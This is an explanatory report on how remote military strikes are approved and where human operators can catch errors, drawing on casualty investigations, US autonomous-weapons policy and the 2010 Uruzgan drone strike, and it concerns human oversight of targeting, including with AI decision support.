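# What Human Operators Catch in Remote Strikes, and What Automation Keeps

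## How a remote strike is decided and where a person can stop it

A remote strike is an attack in which the people who choose, check and hit the target are far from it and know it only through databases, imagery and video. Drone strikes are the most familiar example. Cruise missiles fired from ships and bombs that aircraft drop on stored coordinates also count, since nobody involved needs to see the target with the naked eye. The targeting chain is the sequence of people, databases and machines that leads from the first naming of a target to the weapon's impact. At most of its steps, someone has the power to stop the strike.

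Governments cite that power when they defend remote strikes and, lately, the use of AI in them. It is less clear how effective the power is in practice. Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Judging that claim requires knowing each person's place in the chain, what they can see, and what they can still stop. The account below describes the American chain. Other armed forces divide the work differently, though most have some form of each step.

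### From nomination to approval

Suppose an analyst who studies an enemy's communications comes to believe that a two-storey building at the edge of a town is a command post. Using satellite images, intercepted calls and perhaps an informant's report, the analyst writes a nomination, which explains what the building is for, where it is and why hitting it would matter. The strike is very easy to stop at this point. The analyst can drop the idea, and intelligence colleagues who review the file can dispute the evidence.

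The building then gets an entry in a target database, with an identification number, a category, coordinates and a date. Nearly everyone later in the chain works from this entry. The analysts who maintain the database can correct or withdraw the entry at any time, but they need a reason to reopen a record nobody has complained about, and such databases hold many records.

The next step is positive identification, which means establishing with the required level of certainty that the target is lawful. For a fixed building, analysts do this mostly from the file and imagery. For a vehicle or a person, identification depends on live video and involves more people. A pilot flies the drone, a sensor operator aims its camera, and a screener, an analyst often working from another base, watches the video and tells the crew how many adults it shows, whether anyone carries a weapon, and whether a child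 is present. Any of them can object to the identification, but they can see little outside the camera's view.

Analysts also compare the location with the no-strike list, a register of hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies and other protected sites. A match halts the strike or sends it to a higher authority. The check works only for sites that someone has entered, so if nobody has added a clinic that opened last spring, the analyst sees no warning.

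Specialists then estimate civilian harm. They map the proposed weapon's blast and fragment radius onto the surrounding buildings and use assumptions about how many people are in such buildings by day and by night. If the estimate is too high, they can propose a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse, a different angle or a different time. The standard US method leaves out weapon malfunctions and passers-by whose presence nobody could predict. A strike can therefore kill civilians even when the estimate was zero and everyone followed the method correctly.

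A military lawyer reads the file, the estimate and the rules of engagement, and advises whether the strike would be lawful. The lawyer's objection carries weight, but the decision is formally the commander's. The higher the expected civilian harm, the more senior the commander who has to approve the strike. That commander mostly sees a summary of other people's work: a few images, a category, a number and a legal opinion. A veto is a refusal to approve or carry out a strike before the weapon is released. The commander's veto is the most powerful in the chain, though the commander has the least direct knowledge of the evidence.

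### Last look, release and flight

Somebody may check the target again shortly before the weapon is released. In a drone strike, the same video can be watched by the crew, the screener and the strike cell (the command-post team that directs and approves strikes on targets found during an operation), and any of them can ask for a delay. Many strikes on fixed targets get no such check. Sailors who launch a cruise missile at stored coordinates have no live picture of the building. Unless a commander has put a drone or a satellite over it that day, the newest image in the file may be weeks or months old.

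The pilot of an American drone releases the weapon while the sensor operator typically holds a laser on the aim point. Either can speak up, and the pilot can decline to fire. Calling off an attack already under way, before or after release, is called an abort. The options after release depend on the weapon. A drone's missile may fly for only half a minute or so, but if it follows a laser, the crew can "shift cold", or steer it to an empty place. The BBC reported that one crew did this near Shaddadi, Syria, in 2015. A bomb that steers itself to stored coordinates usually can't be redirected this way. Cruise missiles can fly for an hour or more, and operators can redirect some newer types in flight, but this helps only if someone learns of a reason to do so before the missile hits.

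After impact, analysts study the damage and may discover that the building was a school. Their discovery can prevent a second strike and lead to a correction in the database, but it comes too late to count as a catch. In a catch, a person notices an error and somebody stops or changes the strike because of it.

The steps above apply to deliberate targeting, in which planners choose targets in advance from a list. In dynamic targeting, forces strike targets they find during an operation. If a drone crew watching the same town saw armed men loading a truck, and the strike cell decided to hit it, the process from nomination to impact might take an hour, or a few minutes if troops nearby were under fire. One officer might check the no-strike list, estimate the harm and approve the strike in a single conversation, with a lawyer listening in.

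Deliberate and dynamic strikes fail in different ways, and this affects which errors people can notice. Many people review a deliberate target over weeks and have time to ask questions, but they mostly read the same file and may never watch the place itself. In a dynamic strike, people do watch, sometimes for hours, but they lack time and a second source of information. The two modes sometimes overlap, as when planners put a drone over a building on the target list before they hit it.

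### What can go wrong

Stale data are records that were once right but no longer are. For example, an entry may still list a building as a command post after the command post has moved out and a school has moved in. This kind of error is at issue in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The date on the entry is often the only clue, and it does not show whether anything has changed.

Data can also go out of date quickly. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation which reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear under current US policy whether the swarm may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and who is accountable for the result.

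A crew can also misidentify people when its information is up to date. For example, the camera may show men carrying long tools that the crew mistakes for rifles. Better video helps up to a point, but it also gives the crew more detail to misread.

Planners can have the right building in mind but the wrong coordinates for it, because of a mistyped digit, a mistaken address or two maps with different reference grids. A person can notice this by comparing the aim point with a picture of the intended building. If the mistake is in the database entry, checking the aim point only against that entry won't reveal it, because the two will match.

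Video is nearly useless for detecting civilians who are in the building from the start, because the roof hides them from the camera. It is the best tool in the strike chain for detecting civilians who arrive after the estimate, provided someone is watching the edge of the frame where they appear and the weapon still allows a change.

Finally, the weapon can fail. If a fin jams or a guidance unit loses its signal, the bomb may land on the next street. Nobody in the chain can foresee a particular failure, but testing and the choice of weapon reduce the risk. US policy has defined failure more broadly than mechanical breakdown. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists summarised it, listed human error, breakdowns in the interaction between person and machine, degraded communications, faulty code and enemy cyber attacks alongside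 malfunctions.

### The duty to cancel, and what US policy asks of human judgment

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Even after the attack is approved, Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. However, lawyers widely regard this duty as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

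The International Committee of the Red Cross states in *Precautions in attack* that an attack must stop once it becomes apparent that it is prohibited. Diakonia, a Swedish humanitarian organisation that publishes guides to international humanitarian law, concludes that attackers therefore may not rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. This is especially important for strikes from a list. Queguiner, writing in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, considers the rules on precautions clear standards of conduct despite their flexible wording, which allows for inevitable mistakes and misjudgements.

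The duty to cancel an attack begins when a problem becomes "apparent", meaning that somebody has noticed it. Failures to notice fall under the separate duty to verify, which requires only what is feasible. Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must cancel the attack, so a sensor operator who sees children walk into the frame has as much reason to act on the duty as the general who approved the strike. The text also leaves open whether a human must do the checking. Some lawyers read Article 57 as requiring an analysis that an autonomous system might one day carry out as well as a person.

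American policy comes closer to requiring a person but does not quite require one. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose latest public version dates from January 2023, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Under the directive, designers of both kinds must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The weapons must have performed well under realistic conditions.

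The directive does not define "appropriate levels". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 revision for keeping the phrase from 2012 without clarifying it. By the US account, the vagueness is deliberate. According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. This flexibility is reasonable in a policy that covers both missile defence and drone strikes, but it means the directive does not specify how long a person must look at a target or what that person must have seen.

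When a person can last intervene depends on rules as well as engineering. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as able to run a mission by themselves while an operator supervises and steps in if something goes wrong. Yet in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. An operator of the same aircraft could therefore have to approve every attack or only have the chance to interrupt it, depending on the procedure its users adopt.

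The directive also concerns weapons, and much of the chain comes before any weapon is used. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person to accept or reject. Just Security notes that it is unclear which of the directive's categories would cover AI systems that propose courses of action to commanders. On a plain reading of the directive, an operator who accepts a recommendation after a glance has still selected the target, and the missile then fired is still semi-autonomous.

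In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed by the end of September, but there seems to have been no news of a published update by early December, so the 2023 wording remains the best guide to current policy.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks recorded such an agreement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026), and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed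 to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

### Four steps to a catch

"Involved" can mean a great many things, and it helps to break a catch into parts. Someone has to notice the error. That person has to report it to somebody who can stop the strike (or be that person). The one with authority has to act on the report. And the action has to come in time, while the strike can still be stopped or the weapon can still be turned. Each step is conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of a catch is a product:

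P(catch) = P(noticed) × P(reported, if noticed) × P(acted on, if reported) × P(in time, if acted on)

With invented but plausible values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, the product is 0.30. Out of 100 errors, people notice 70 and report 56; commanders act on about 34 of those reports, and about 30 of the actions come in time. So even when people notice most errors, 70 of 100 can still get through. About 26 of those 70 are unheeded warnings, in which a person notices and records or reports an error but the strike goes ahead anyway. Another 14 are errors that somebody noticed but didn't report, and an investigator may never learn of them.

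Perfect eyesight would raise the catch rate only to 0.43 if the other values stayed the same. Raising only the third value, the share of reports that commanders act on, from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise it to 0.45. The weakest step has the most room for improvement, and there is no particular reason to expect that step to be observation.

Additional reviewers catch fewer errors when they all rely on the same information. If three people each had a 0.7 chance of noticing an error and their chances were independent, at least one of them would notice it 97% of the time. But three reviewers who read the same outdated database entry share its mistake, so the second and third may add very little. The chance of noticing an error and the time left to act on it also depend on the kind of error. A wrong database entry often leaves weeks to act but is unlikely to be noticed, while nearly everyone notices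 a motorcycle that rides into the frame after the weapon is released, when only seconds remain.

Psychologists have named three habits that shift these values. Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst may follow wrong advice by accepting a software match without opening the imagery, or miss a danger the machine did not flag by assuming that a building is harmless to its neighbours because no warning appeared. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's correct advice, for instance after seeing the machine fail once. Confirmation bias is reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. It can occur without a machine. For example, a crew that expects fighters may mistake a long object for a rifle.

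Automation bias and confirmation bias mainly make people less likely to notice an error, though a commander who already believes the target is valid may also dismiss a correct report. Algorithm aversion is harder to classify because it can look like vigilance. A person who rejected every recommendation would stop every error in the list, but also every sound strike. A count of stopped errors is therefore of little use without a count of the sound strikes the same people stopped by mistake.

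## Counts of stopped strikes and of mistaken ones

To judge how well people check strikes, we would need four numbers: the strikes on wrong targets that they stopped, those they let through, the strikes on valid targets that they stopped by mistake, and those they approved. No armed force, including those of the United States and Britain, appears to publish all four, or even the share of proposed strikes that someone vetoes. Outsiders must rely on a few described cases, statistics on aircraft that returned with their bombs, and military files on strikes that may have killed civilians.

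### Why a veto rate would not be enough

Suppose planners propose 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer who stops 60% of the wrong targets and 2% of the right ones vetoes 49 in all, 30 wrong and 19 right, and lets 20 wrong targets through. A careless reviewer who vetoes 49 targets at random without opening the files will stop two or three wrong ones and let about 48 through. Both reviewers have a veto rate of 4.9%.

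Then the planners improve their work, and only 5 of the next 1,000 targets are wrong. The careful reviewer, working as before, vetoes 3 of the wrong targets and about 20 right ones, and approves the other 2 wrong targets.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets per 1,000 | Vetoes | Correct vetoes | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 49 | 30 | 20 |
| Careless | 50 | 49 | 2 or 3 | about 48 |
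| Careful | 5 | about 23 | 3 | 2 |

The careful reviewer's veto rate has fallen by half and the strikes have become much safer, although the reviewer's skill hasn't changed. A veto rate alone therefore measures neither skill nor safety. It can also mislead a commander about a reviewer's value. Most of the careful reviewer's vetoes were correct with the bad list, but about 20 of 23 are mistakes with the good one. A commander who looks into a few of these vetoes may well conclude that the reviewer is just getting in the way.

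### Strikes that somebody called off

The Shaddadi case of 9 September 2015 is probably the clearest abort on the public record. In the Pentagon's account, which the BBC published, a coalition drone had already released its weapon at a checkpoint under Islamic State control when a motorcycle carrying civilians approached. The crew steered the weapon into an empty field nearby. Because they could redirect it themselves, they needed only two of the four steps to a catch, noticing the problem and acting in time. They did not have to report it or persuade anyone.

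The public knows about Shaddadi because the Pentagon chose to describe it. Other aborts have become public only because something went wrong afterwards. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a New York Times investigation, describes a strike in Mosul in March 2017 near an Islamic State mortar tube. Operators twice aborted the release because civilians had entered the frame. When they did strike, shrapnel killed a man pushing a cart down the road. The two aborts became public through the military casualty file on his death, and would probably have left no public trace if nobody had died.

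Lieutenant General John Hesterman, who commanded the coalition's air operations over Iraq and Syria, came closest to giving a count of errors that people caught. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said that the initial identification of the enemy on the ground had been wrong more than 100 times by the time he left. Islamic State fighters often dressed like Iraqi soldiers or pretended to be friendly forces, so the coalition sometimes waited while Iraqi units got organized and air planners learned where those units were. In many of these cases, acting on the first report would have killed friendly troops.

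The number is useful, but Hesterman did not give the total number of calls or the number of wrong calls that led to a strike. His examples also concern Iraqi soldiers, whose commanders were working with the coalition and could tell it where their men were. A family sheltering in a house usually has no way to do this, so a good record with friendly troops is weak evidence of how often the coalition caught mistakes about civilians.

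### Aircraft that came home with their bombs

Politicians and reporters have more often cited the share of sorties (flights by a single aircraft) that end without a weapon release. In July 2015, General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee that 65% of aircraft over Iraq were returning with their weapons, compared with 83% at a similar stage in Afghanistan in 2012 (Air Force Times, 2015). He attributed the unused weapons to a lack of available targets, not to pilots refusing to strike.

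Defense Secretary Ashton Carter gave the same committee a breakdown by type of sortie. Of the sorties that took off with a planned target, such as a building, 93% dropped their bombs, compared with only about 37% of dynamic sorties, according to The Washington Times (2015). Dempsey's 65% fits these figures best if he was talking about dynamic sorties alone. Since the planned sorties had an approved target, the 7% that dropped nothing may be the nearest thing to an upper limit on how often somebody stopped a deliberate strike after take-off. The true share was presumably lower, because bad weather, a faulty aircraft or a target that had moved would also send a pilot home.

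The Washington Times reported that nearly 75% of US bombing runs in the first four months of 2015 ended without a weapons release, mainly because of a lack of intelligence from the ground. People disagreed about what this figure meant for sorties without a planned target. Hesterman told reporters that it was "probably right", since aircraft were over the battlefield around the clock and often could not find enemy forces who were clear of civilians (Air & Space Forces Magazine). Zenko (2015) noted in *Comparing the Islamic State Air War with History* that some critics blamed rules of engagement that put whole categories of targets off limits, while others blamed military lawyers. Hesterman denied that the coalition was passing up large numbers of Islamic State targets it had seen. He added that approval took longer when civilians were at risk, but only by minutes (*No Micromanagement of Iraq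 Campaign, Air Boss Says*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

So the figure reflects both restraint and a lack of targets, and over time the lack of targets mattered far more. Air Forces Central (AFCENT), the US Air Force command for the Middle East, publishes yearly totals for Iraq and Syria. The 2015 row below comes from AFCENT (2019) and the later rows from AFCENT (2021).

| Year | Sorties | Sorties with a release | Share without a release |
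|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 21,116 | 9,912 | 53% |
| 2016 | 21,181 | 11,825 | 44% |
| 2017 | 19,680 | 9,944 | 49% |
| 2018 | 16,056 | 1,591 | 90% |
| 2019 | 13,694 | 976 | 93% |
| 2020 | 10,437 | 255 | 98% |

Pilots had much less left to bomb in 2018 because the Islamic State had lost Mosul and Raqqa the year before; they had not become twice as careful. A comparison with Afghanistan supports this explanation. In 2016, about 12% of sorties in Afghanistan released a weapon, against 56% in Iraq and Syria, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, although the same command ran both air campaigns.

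The figures have other faults as a stand-in for vetoes. Air & Space Forces Magazine labels them as sorties by manned aircraft, so they leave out drones. Air Force Times (2017) noted that even the command's count of weapons covered only aircraft under its own control, and may have missed thousands of strikes by Army helicopters and drones. Sorties also don't match individual decisions to strike, because one flight may involve five proposed targets or none, and a flight that aborts two strikes and then fires counts only as a flight with a release. The figures also leave out vetoes by an analyst or a lawyer days before take-off.

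### Crews and analysts who refused

Refusals are easier to document than to count. In December 2021, the New York Times reported on Talon Anvil, a secret American strike cell that directed attacks on the Islamic State in Syria from 2014 to 2019 and at times had fewer than 20 people. The report drew on officials who had worked with the cell, four of them on hundreds of strikes. According to a summary in Stars and Stripes (2021), pilots refused to drop bombs on questionable targets, and Air Force intelligence analysts argued with the cell over whether the people on screen were fighters or children. Senior CIA officials complained to special operations leaders. Members of the cell also occasionally refused to take part in strikes, and said the chain of command ignored the concerns they reported.

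In terms of the four steps, these people noticed and reported problems, and the process failed when nobody acted on the reports. A pilot's refusal is stronger than an analyst's objection because the pilot controls the weapon's release. But a refusal stops the strike permanently only if nobody assigns the target to another aircraft.

The officials also said that Talon Anvil called many strikes self-defence, even when the target was far from any fighting. This let the cell avoid the slower checks that apply to planned strikes. Two of them said that its members turned drone cameras away at key moments so that investigators would have no footage. If so, the cell's mistakes are harder to count.

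Several current and former special operations officers denied any widespread pattern of carelessness. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force sergeant who had directed strikes, wrote a detailed rebuttal for the Lieber Institute, *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). He argued that every American strike cell works under a senior commander's authority, and that self-defence can properly cover an enemy column still miles away but closing in. He dismissed the allegations as "a handful of unvetted anecdotes". Bryant is right that the Times gave no rate, and four officials cannot establish one, but his essay does not address the refusals.

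One piece of Bryant's evidence is also weaker than it looks. He cited a 2018 military review to show that letting lower-ranking commanders approve strikes did not directly cause more civilian casualties. This seems to be the review that Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser, helped write. Lewis told Khan that almost all of his analysis of the casualty files had been cut, and that the report relied mainly on interviews with the officers who assess casualties.

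Two books describe refusal and doubt from the crew's side. Joseph Chapa, a drone pilot with an Oxford doctorate, wrote *Is Remote Warfare Moral?*, which often reads like a defence of drone crews' capacity for moral judgment, according to NDU Press (2023). Crews normally get permission to release a weapon from a controller who works with the ground commander. They can disagree with this controller, though it may be awkward for everyone, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Is Remote Warfare Moral*. Peter Lee's *Reaper Force* tells the stories of Reaper drone crews, often in their own words, and War on the Rocks considers its main achievement to be showing how involved the crews are. Such accounts are good evidence that crews make their own judgments. They can't be used to work out a refusal rate, because people tell interviewers about the strikes they remember, and they easily forget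 routine missions on which nobody thought of objecting.

Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, are more skeptical of the crew's influence. In their model of how a strike gets approved, the intelligence officer who briefs the commander has the most influence, then the analysts, and the drone operators the least. They write that operators protest only when a strike is manifestly illegal, and usually afterwards. The Talon Anvil refusals suggest that this is too sweeping, since those pilots objected in advance to doubtful targets. Such refusals could still be rare.

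### Errors that nobody stopped

The evidence on mistaken strikes that were carried out is much better, mostly because of Khan's work. Khan used freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 internal assessments of claims that airstrikes had harmed civilians in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The assessments cover strikes by crewed aircraft as well as drones. The military had judged 216 of the claims credible, meaning that the strike more likely than not caused civilian casualties. Times reporters then visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. At 35 of the credible sites, they located the exact point of impact and found survivors or witnesses.

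The causes looked quite different on the ground. The table compares them, counting both deaths and injuries as casualties. The shares overlap because a strike can have more than one cause.

| Cause | In the military's credible cases | At the sites the Times visited |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians mistaken for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents, nearly a third of casualties |
| Civilians present but undetected | a fifth of cases | 37% of incidents, nearly three quarters of casualties |
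| Someone entered the area after release | over half of cases, 10% of casualties | no figure |
| Secondary explosions | nearly a third of casualties | half of casualties |

The most likely reason for the gap is that the military mostly investigated with the same kind of video it had used to choose the target. If a man walks into the frame while the weapon is falling, anyone who replays the footage can see the problem. Hathaway and Khan (2024) found in *“Mistakes” in War* that these are the deaths the military is most likely to discover by itself. But a misidentified man looks the same on the replay as he did before the strike, so he may stay recorded as a fighter unless someone goes there and asks who he was. In a dissenting footnote to the 2018 review, Lewis and a colleague had already said they expected misidentifications to be systematically undercounted because there were so few American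 troops on the ground.

The 17% is also imprecise. If it refers to the 35 sites, it means six incidents, and chance could put the true share anywhere from about 8% to 33%. The sites were not a random sample, because reporters had to be able to reach them and find witnesses, and strikes with many victims are easier to find. The direction of the gap with the military's 4% is still more certain than its size, since even the low end of that range is twice the military's figure.

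At the sites the Times visited, misidentification was just as frequent in strikes planned far in advance as in those against imminent threats. In January 2017, a planned strike on a "foreign fighter headquarters" in Mosul hit three family homes and killed 16 people, while Islamic State buildings down the street were untouched. The military reviewed 82 seconds of footage taken after the strike, saw no dead civilians and rejected the claim that civilians had died. The official record listed the strike as a success until September 2020, when the military acknowledged the deaths after years of questions from the Times.

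Confirmation bias appears repeatedly in the files. In November 2016, a task force in Syria mistook white bags in a walled compound for explosives and hit a truck that had left the compound. The blast seemed to set off secondary explosions, which helped the task force win approval to bomb three buildings. A later review found that the apparent secondary explosions were reflections from a nearby building, and that the compound was more likely a cotton gin. The first mistake had produced evidence for the next strikes, and nobody in the chain could check it independently. The spokesman for US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, told Khan that confirmation bias was "a real concern", citing the 2021 drone strike in Kabul.

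Some files contain warnings that planners did not heed. In March 2016, the coalition was considering a strike on a suspected chemical weapons site in a residential part of West Mosul. Surveillance had shown ten children playing nearby. Planners classed them as passing through, so they proposed to bomb at night. At the meeting to validate the target, one participant disagreed because local customs about where children may play led her to believe that they lived in or near the compound. The strike went ahead. The military later judged a report of ten dead children credible, and the Times counted 21 dead civilians at the site, as Hathaway and Khan recount.

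A year later, the target file for one "headquarters" in Tabqa, Syria, contained a warning that the intelligence was insufficient and that there was no surveillance video. The intelligence was a single report, nearly six months old, that an Islamic State security chief had visited the place. Officials nonetheless took the building off a no-strike list because they believed that only the Islamic State used it. The strikes on this building and a second supposed headquarters killed at least ten civilians. Nobody knows how many other warnings people gave, because a spoken doubt gets into these files only if somebody writes it down and the strike is later reviewed.

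Planners can also satisfy a check without removing the danger. Before the June 2015 bombing of a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, American targeting staff had to get the estimate of civilian deaths down to zero because the Dutch air force would not carry out the strike otherwise. The chief of targets told investigators that his staff had spent hours "working and reworking" the target to make the estimate "executable", which he called standard practice. They changed the weapons until the model predicted no civilian deaths. This met the Dutch requirement but left the risk from the factory's own explosives, which blew up in the strike and killed as many as 70 people.

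The files have large gaps. Most were opened because an outside group, a journalist or someone on social media made a claim, so a strike that nobody reported is missing. The military rejected more than half of the non-credible claims because it could not match them to a strike in its logs, and Khan found many cases in which the logs were incomplete or wrong. Investigators visited a strike site in only one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. In many cases the unit that carried out the strike also investigated it. The files give a minimum count of the errors that got through. Since they start with a claim of harm, they don't record how many similar errors people caught in time, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

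Lewis's work on drone strikes outside declared war zones faces a related problem. In *Rethinking the Drone War*, Lewis and Vavrichek (2016) collected studies of American operations in Pakistan and Yemen, including drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2013. Using open sources, they found that the US government's civilian death figures for Pakistan differed significantly from nearly every other estimate. Part of the difficulty is deciding whom to count as a civilian. They note that under international humanitarian law, a dead person whose status is in doubt counts as one. A government that counted such people as fighters would lower its civilian toll and hide its misidentifications. Researchers who use open sources don't have to rely on the government's word, but they can rarely learn what the crew thought it was looking at, so these sources are better for counting deaths than for finding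 the share that misidentification caused.

Lewis told the Times that the civilian casualty rate in Syria rose significantly in each year that Talon Anvil operated, and reached ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan. Fighting in crowded cities may explain some of the difference, but he considered the rate much higher than one should expect from an American unit.

Official counting remains slow, so the lessons of one campaign may not be available until the next is well under way. In August 2026, two unnamed officials described the Pentagon's latest annual casualty report to The Intercept (2026). The report found that three incidents had "likely" harmed civilians. Another 15 attacks in Yemen were still under review, more than a year after the air campaign had ended. One attack, on a migrant detention centre, had killed 68 people, according to one of the officials.

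### What a stricter rule did in Pakistan

If people stop more errors when their orders demand more certainty, stricter orders should lead to fewer deaths. Raman and colleagues tested this on American drone strikes in Pakistan. Under the older standard of "reasonable certainty", officials could approve a strike they expected to kill some civilians. The Obama administration replaced it with "near certainty" that the target was the right one and that no civilian would be harmed. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. President Obama announced the policy in May 2013, but officials told the researchers that it had been in use well before then.

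The researchers used casualty estimates from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, and took the midpoint of each high and low figure. Their method, a regression discontinuity in time, looks for a sudden jump in a series on the date when a rule changes. In its simplest form, the equation is

deaths in month *m* = α + β × Cutoff + f(date) + ε

Cutoff is 0 before the new rule and 1 afterwards. The term f(date) accounts for any gradual trend, such as one caused by slowly improving cameras, and ε is the random variation in individual months. β is the sudden change at the cutoff, which the researchers attribute to the rule.

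The researchers set the cutoff at July 2011 and compared the 22 months on either side. They estimated that civilian deaths fell by about 12.6 a month and, in a separate estimate, by 2.2 per strike. The share of the dead who were fighters, which they call precision, rose by almost 20 percentage points. With a wider window of 48 months, the estimates shrink to 8.5 deaths a month, 1.1 per strike and 12 percentage points. Brookings' *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes. Here’s how*, a summary by the same researchers, gives raw totals of 607 civilian deaths in 263 strikes before the cutoff and 90 in 167 after it, a drop from 2.3 deaths per strike to about 0.5.

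The fall in deaths is large and hard to dispute, but it is less certain that the rule caused it. In the researchers' most cautious calculation, which they label "robust", none of the six estimates is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though the monthly estimate with the narrower window comes close (p = 0.069). They also found no significant jump at the cutoff when they looked at strikes one by one instead of month by month, even though the rule is supposed to work on each strike.

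The date is a bigger problem. Nobody outside the government knows exactly when the rule took effect, so the researchers chose July 2011 partly from interviews and partly by searching the casualty data for a break in the trend. A cutoff chosen because deaths fell there will tend to show a fall in deaths. Their search put the break between May and August 2011, and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden took place that May. Lewis and Vavrichek note that the raid had lasting effects on American relations with Pakistan, which could have changed how the drone campaign operated. Raman and colleagues also acknowledge that targets may have changed their behaviour, or that the most dangerous militants may already have been dead, leaving less pressing targets and more time to wait.

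However, they found no sudden change in the number of strikes or fighters killed, though one might expect such a change if the campaign had run out of targets. Their simulation suggests that the rule saved about 320 lives, but it assumes that without the rule, later strikes would have been as deadly as earlier ones under Obama, which is a strong assumption when so much else was changing.

The study also measures deaths, not stopped strikes. Strikes did not drop suddenly, which suggests that if the rule worked, it was not because people vetoed a large share of proposals. They may instead have waited until a man left his house, chosen a smaller weapon or never nominated the doubtful targets. Raman and colleagues think that the rule worked mainly through closer scrutiny of the intelligence officer's case, the harm estimate and the legal review. If so, most of its effect came in the offices where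 people prepare and approve a strike, well before a crew has the target on screen.

The rule probably also prevented some strikes on sound targets, because people who could not be sure enough stopped them or never proposed them. A policy analyst told the researchers that near certainty had led to "missed opportunities" to strike terrorists, and intelligence officers who had applied the standard made similar assessments. The researchers found the claim difficult to confirm, and there is still no public count of such cases.

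## Strikes watched on video: who noticed what, and when

Investigators of a few notorious attacks collected radio transcripts, chat logs and sworn interviews, and later released some of them. These records show how doubts passed from the people who had them to the people who could stop a strike, which casualty counts don't.

Like the casualty files that Khan obtained, these records cover only strikes that caused harm, so they leave out the errors that people caught in time. They also leave out false alarms, such as an analyst reporting a child when there was none. The investigators knew the outcome from the first day, and a remark about a child stands out in a transcript once the reader knows that children died. Most of the investigators also belonged to the armed force that had carried out the strike. The files are more reliable on who had which information at which minute than on who was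 to blame.

### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) recounts that three Chinook helicopters left an American outpost in southern Afghanistan at 2:45 that morning, taking American special forces and Afghan troops to search the village of Khod. Before dawn, an AC-130 gunship and a Predator drone began to follow vehicles a few kilometres to the north. The passengers were villagers, most of them from the Hazara minority. Some hoped to find work in Iran, while others were returning to university or going to see a doctor.

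In *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, published on Geographical Imaginations, the geographer Derek Gregory reconstructed the next hours from the army's investigation file. The drone's pilot, sensor operator and mission coordinator sat at an air base in Nevada. The screeners were in Florida and could type messages to the coordinator but had no direct line to the troops. The pilot spoke by radio to a controller in Khod, who advised the ground commander. A special forces command post in Kandahar had the drone's video on a large screen.

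At 5:34, as the gunship was leaving because it was low on fuel, the pilot and the sensor operator thought they saw a man with a rifle. The screeners typed that there was a possible weapon, and the pilot immediately radioed this to the controller. Two minutes later, the screeners reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and at 5:38 they reported two. The crew was much less ready to accept this. The sensor operator doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour. The pilot wanted to know why the screeners hadn't said "possible child", and why they were so quick to call children but not a rifle. He still passed the report on, as "two possible children".

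In the chat log, as an intelligence sergeant read it to the investigators, the screeners wrote simply of children. The pilot seems to have added the word "possible", which summaries of the case often attribute to the screeners. The sergeant later maintained that the calls had all been "possible", so the point is not quite settled. In the transcript, the controller heard about children twice, but in a weakened form. Summaries often leave this out too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the army's report found that the crew led the ground commander to believe that the vehicles held only armed insurgents.

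At 5:40, the screeners reported a man helping a child into a car. The crew saw what looked like a scuffle, and a minute later the pilot told the controller about the "potential use of human shields" without asking the screeners. Around 7:30, the controller asked whether the children were toddlers or teenagers. The crew said early teens, again without consulting the screeners. The screeners then agreed and reduced their count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

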